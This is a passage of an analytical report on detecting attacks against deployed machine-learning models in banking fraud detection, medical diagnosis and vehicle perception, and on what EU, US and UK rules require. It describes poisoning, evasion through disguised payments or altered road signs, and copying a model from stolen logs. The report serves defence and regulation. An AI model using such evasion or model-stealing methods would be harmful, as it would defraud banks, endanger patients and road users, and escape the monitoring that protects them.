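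A vehicle can't wait for an analyst, and it may have no connection when an attack happens. It has to detect the problem on board and choose a safe response, such as slowing down or asking an attentive driver to take over. It can store a short recording and upload it later. Microsoft suspended its chatbot Tay after the poisoning attack, but Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that a company may not be able to suspend models that run on devices outside its own computer systems. A maker may need days to send a corrected model to every car, so it should prepare a restricted mode in advance, perhaps one that ignores any sign raising the speed limit unless the new limit matches a stored map.

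### Privacy, stolen logs and analysts' time

Detailed logs can reveal a lot about customers, even without their names. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that, with AI agents, timestamps and details of activity could help somebody identify a user. Card payments carry a similar risk, because a few purchases at known times and places may point to one person. A bank can replace card numbers with codes, keep the key elsewhere and delete the most revealing details first, but deletion also removes evidence, as it does with a car's images.

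The logs may also attract attackers. A thief who stole one day's records would have 1,000,000 inputs with the model's scores, which could be used to train a copy of the model. The thief would not have to send any queries, so monitoring query patterns would not reveal the theft. The bank could store the inputs and scores separately, let only a few investigators combine them, and record every time they do. It should also protect the logs from alteration so that an intruder can't erase the evidence.

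Storage is a smaller problem for a bank. At two kilobytes per payment, the records would take up two gigabytes a day, or about 730 gigabytes a year. Staff time would cost much more. If each of the 400 daily reviews took five minutes, the bank would need about four full-time reviewers. Automated messages to cardholders could reduce the work, though some people would not reply. Spending half an hour on each of the four ordinary suspicious series would take an analyst another two hours a day.

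### Can a small organisation buy the service?

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) is the best evidence about which AI security services are for sale in the UK. Between November 2025 and January 2026, researchers surveyed 50 companies that sell these services. An earlier study had found 111 such companies in the UK, so the survey probably reached a large share of the market. However, its findings rely on the companies' own descriptions of their services.

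Penetration testing, in which a specialist tries to break into a system, was the most common service. For AI, it often includes attempts to manipulate a model. Services for models already in use were much less standardised. No more than a handful of companies offered any one of these services, and many providers described their monitoring methods as bespoke or experimental. Smaller companies typically offered only one or two services related to AI. An organisation could therefore buy a penetration test fairly easily, but might struggle to find a company to monitor its model every day.

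The companies estimated what one customer would pay each year for their most popular services.

| Estimated yearly cost | AI security services | Software security services |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | Not given separately |
| Under £5,000 | Not given separately | 39% |
| £50,000 or more | 37% | 7% |

DSIT concludes that cost is less likely to be a significant barrier for smaller organisations developing AI or software. This seems too optimistic for AI monitoring. The free services may help a small firm get started, but the overall figures do not show whether any include continuous monitoring. A service costing £50,000 a year is unlikely to pay for itself at a firm with one low-risk model.

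A small bank may do better to ask the supplier of its fraud model to monitor that model. The supplier already employs people who understand the model and could spread the cost over many customers. The bank would still need its own list of models, a named owner and records of refused payments, but it could manage those without buying a specialist service. Suppliers may offer more if customers ask, since about 70% of the AI security companies surveyed said substantially higher demand would encourage them to expand their services.

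## What do laws and standards require organisations to detect?

A bank, hospital or vehicle maker can ignore much of the advice on monitoring models without breaking the law. Most of the relevant rules require organisations to detect intrusions into computer systems, fix known weaknesses or report serious harm. The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring some AI systems to have measures for detecting attacks on the model itself. But that requirement does not apply yet, and when it does, it will not cover payment-fraud models or apply directly to vehicles.

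### Three articles of the AI Act

The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online text, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The provider's technical measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

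As the law firm Lewis Silkin commented, the Act does little to indicate what "where appropriate" might mean. A supplier could reasonably argue that a detector that raises thousands of false alarms a day is not appropriate.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also fits poorly with the view of Siva Kumar and colleagues, who judged that most attacks on models do not violate authorisation in the traditional sense. For example, a clinic that alters its own images before sending them to an insurer has permission to send images. However, Article 15 names poisoning and evasion without repeating the authorisation condition, so a court would probably not exclude attackers with genuine accounts.

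A separate paragraph of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers accidental errors and requires systems to be as resilient as possible to faults and inconsistencies. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues argue that both requirements demand resilience against disruptions to performance, and identify shortcomings in their wording. A provider may not know which paragraph an error falls under, because noise hidden by an attacker and a badly adjusted scanner can produce the same wrong answer.

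Article 72 covers monitoring after sale. According to the European Commission's online text, the provider must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life to evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements include Article 15, so a provider should arguably check that its defences still work. But Article 72 does not mention attackers, and a provider could write a monitoring plan consisting mostly of accuracy figures and customer complaints. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template for these plans.

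Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The time limits for reporting run from when the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

| Incident | Latest time for the report |
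|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| A widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The provider must report once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspicion of a link is enough. An attack that nobody suspects will therefore produce no report, and neither will one that the system's users stop before it does harm. Article 73 helps preserve evidence, because the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the causes. Retraining the model could be such an alteration.

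### When the duties begin

The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the EU AI Act to postpone its requirements for high-risk systems. These will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

It is less clear when incident reporting starts. The amendment moved the dates only for the first three sections of Chapter III, which include Article 15. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, and artificialintelligenceact.eu still lists 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 73. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the later dates for reporting too. The later dates make more sense, because the rules that define a high-risk system were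 also postponed.

Older systems may be exempt for much longer. If a supplier lawfully sells the first unit of a diagnostic model in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new copy in 2032 that has no measures for detecting attacks. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by 2 August 2030.

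Providers also lack technical standards to follow. If a system conforms to a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has officially published for this purpose, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirements. An updated version of the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The rest, including any on security, were still in development after two missed deadlines.

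### Fraud detection: an exception and two kinds of banking rule

*Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the exception. The legal news site Mondaq reports that it covers a system if fraud detection is its main intended use. A model that only scores card payments would be outside the category anyway, because it does not assess whether anyone can repay a loan. If a bank also used the score to decide who gets credit, it would have to reassess whether the system is high-risk.

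The rules are stricter for other fraud detectors. *Essential Services*, a European Commission list of examples, classes a system that flags possible fraud in sickness benefit applications as high-risk. The law firm William Fry notes that the draft guidelines contain no fraud exception for systems that price life and health insurance. These categories depend on how a decision could affect someone's rights, not on how many people want to fool the model. As a result, the supplier of a benefits model will have to consider evasion, but a bank has no such duty under Article 15, even if criminals target its model every day.

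The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks since January 2025. Article 10 requires them to have mechanisms that promptly detect anomalous activities, with alert thresholds and automatic alerts for the staff who respond. Banks must also monitor user activity and test their systems, and the largest undergo simulated attacks, usually at least every three years. These duties cover much of what a good monitoring plan would need.

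DORA may not cover evasion by a customer. It defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of network and information systems and harms data or services. A fraudster who logs in with the right password and disguises a payment has not obviously compromised any system. A supervisor could argue that a series of refused and adjusted payments is anomalous activity, but a bank could answer that it already treats such payments as fraud. Poisoning through an altered database fits the definition of an incident much better.

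DORA requires banks to report major incidents. The first notice is due within four hours of the bank classifying an incident as major, and within 24 hours of the bank becoming aware of it. If a bank records disguised payments only as card fraud, nobody will consider whether to report them under DORA.

US guidance on model risk has followed the pattern of SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. It advised banks to monitor performance by having independent staff test each model, comparing its predictions with actual results, and continuing to check that it worked as intended when products, customers or markets changed. SR 11-7 did not discuss deliberate attacks, and supervisory guidance does not have the force of law. A separate, binding US rule requires banks to notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a serious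 computer-security incident has occurred.

### Diagnosis: the clearest duty, but not until 2028

An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Most diagnostic software in the EU meets these conditions. In December 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the device rules, including by moving medical devices to the part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). According to *Healthcare and Life Sciences*, a briefing by the law firm Gleiss Lutz, Parliament and the Council rejected the move in May 2026. Article 15 will therefore apply to these devices.

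The Commission could still narrow the duty. By 2 August 2027 it must specify where existing product laws already give equal or better protection, and it may limit the AI Act's requirements in those areas, including Article 15 but not Articles 72 and 73. Under the amendment, any such limit must not reduce the Act's overall level of protection. Device makers may also include the monitoring required by Article 72 in the monitoring they already do under the device rules.

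For medical devices, Article 73 reports cover only breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. If a patient dies after a model misses a tumour, the maker would report the death under the device rules instead. Neither kind of report would reveal the model's error if the hospital believes the tumour grew later.

In the United States, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to makers of new "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyber threats. The maker must give the FDA a plan to "monitor, identify, and address" vulnerabilities and exploits after sale, and must list the device's software components. It must also supply updates that correct known, unacceptable vulnerabilities on a regular cycle and critical ones as soon as possible.

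This works well for an outdated software component, which the maker can replace. It is harder to apply to evasion, because no single update removes that weakness, and a maker could argue that the remaining risk is too small to be "unacceptable". Section 524B covers exploits as well as vulnerabilities, so a maker that learned of a real attack on its model could not ignore it. However, the section does not require the maker to examine scans for signs of an attack.

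FDA guidance is more specific but not binding. The agency's 2025 guidance on cybersecurity in applications for new devices recommends that makers design the devices to detect and log security events. Its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices lists poisoning, evasion and model stealing among the threats that makers should consider.

### Vehicle control: a duty to detect cyber-attacks

Vehicles fall under Section B of Annex I, so Articles 15, 72 and 73 do not apply to them directly. The amendment's introductory text says that vehicle law and the other laws in this group will "in due course" include requirements corresponding to Articles 8 to 15, but it gives no date for vehicles.

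The main rule for now is UN Regulation 155, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024. A carmaker cannot sell a model unless an authority has approved the carmaker's system for managing cyber security. The carmaker must continually monitor cars on the road, be able to detect cyber-attacks from vehicle data and logs, and provide enough data to analyse both attempted and successful attacks. It must report the results to the authority at least once a year, including any new attacks. Of the binding rules discussed here, the regulation comes closest to requiring attack monitoring in one of the three settings.

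It is unclear whether the regulation covers a sticker on a road sign. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components, but a sticker can make a camera system fail while the camera, computer and network all work as designed. The regulation's annex of example threats concentrates on servers, communications, software updates and physical access to the vehicle's electronics. A maker could therefore monitor the car's network carefully, as an operations centre does, and never compare sign readings with a map. The United States does not apply the regulation.

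ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard from 2021, describes how to do much of this work, including collecting information about threats, deciding which events matter, analysing weaknesses and responding to incidents. The standard is voluntary, but vehicle makers use it to support their applications under Regulation 155 and can require by contract that suppliers follow it. It does not prescribe a method for detecting attacks on perception models.

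### The UK code

The UK's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) comes closest of these rules to recommending attack monitoring for all three settings. It covers every type of AI, and one of its 13 principles concerns monitoring. Organisations that run an AI system "shall" log system and user actions to support investigations. They "should" also analyse the logs for anomalies, security breaches and unexpected behaviour, including the effects of drift or poisoning, and "should" track performance for changes that could affect security.

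The code is voluntary, so even its "shall" provisions are not binding. DSIT's *Government response to the Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) reports that 80% of the 116 people and organisations that answered the question supported a voluntary code followed by an international standard. Some of the others wanted mandatory requirements immediately, but the government declined, citing the support for its approach.

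ETSI EN 304 223, the standard that followed, builds on the code and is also voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. In June, a government minister told the UK Parliament (2026) that small and medium-sized businesses "should consider" it when they adopt AI tools. The minister also said that work was still under way on a conformity assessment, a way to check whether an organisation meets the standard. A hospital could already name the standard in a contract, but it would have to agree with the supplier on what counts as proof.

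### Comparing the duties

The table includes only rules that bind organisations, now or from a fixed date.

| Setting | Detect attacks on the model | Fix known weaknesses | Report harm or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | No explicit duty; DORA requires banks to detect anomalies and cyber-attacks | DORA: fix problems that tests reveal | DORA: major incidents; US: serious computer-security incidents |
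| Diagnosis | EU: yes, "where appropriate", from August 2028; US: no explicit duty, but a plan to monitor for exploits | US: updates under section 524B; EU: device rules and, from 2028, Article 15 | EU and US: device incident reports; EU: also breaches of fundamental-rights law |
| Vehicle control | No explicit duty; Regulation 155 requires makers to detect cyber-attacks on vehicles | Regulation 155: respond to threats and vulnerabilities | Regulation 155: yearly report on monitoring, including new attacks |

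The requirements to detect attacks, in the first column, are the weakest in every setting. Fixing weaknesses and reporting harm are easier to regulate because an inspector can check whether a maker issued an update or met a deadline.

Authorities enforce some of these rules. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because the car did not meet the cyber security requirements. The FDA can refuse applications that lack the information required by section 524B. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million to settle US allegations that it had sold government agencies machines with software vulnerabilities, a case brought under a law against defrauding the government. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. None of these cases concerned a failure to monitor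 a fraud-detection, diagnostic or driving model for attacks.

Regulators would find it hard to prove that a vehicle maker had failed to detect attacks on its cameras, because a yearly report that lists no attacks could mean either that none occurred or that the maker missed them. An approval authority could instead ask the maker to simulate altered road signs and show how many its monitoring detected.
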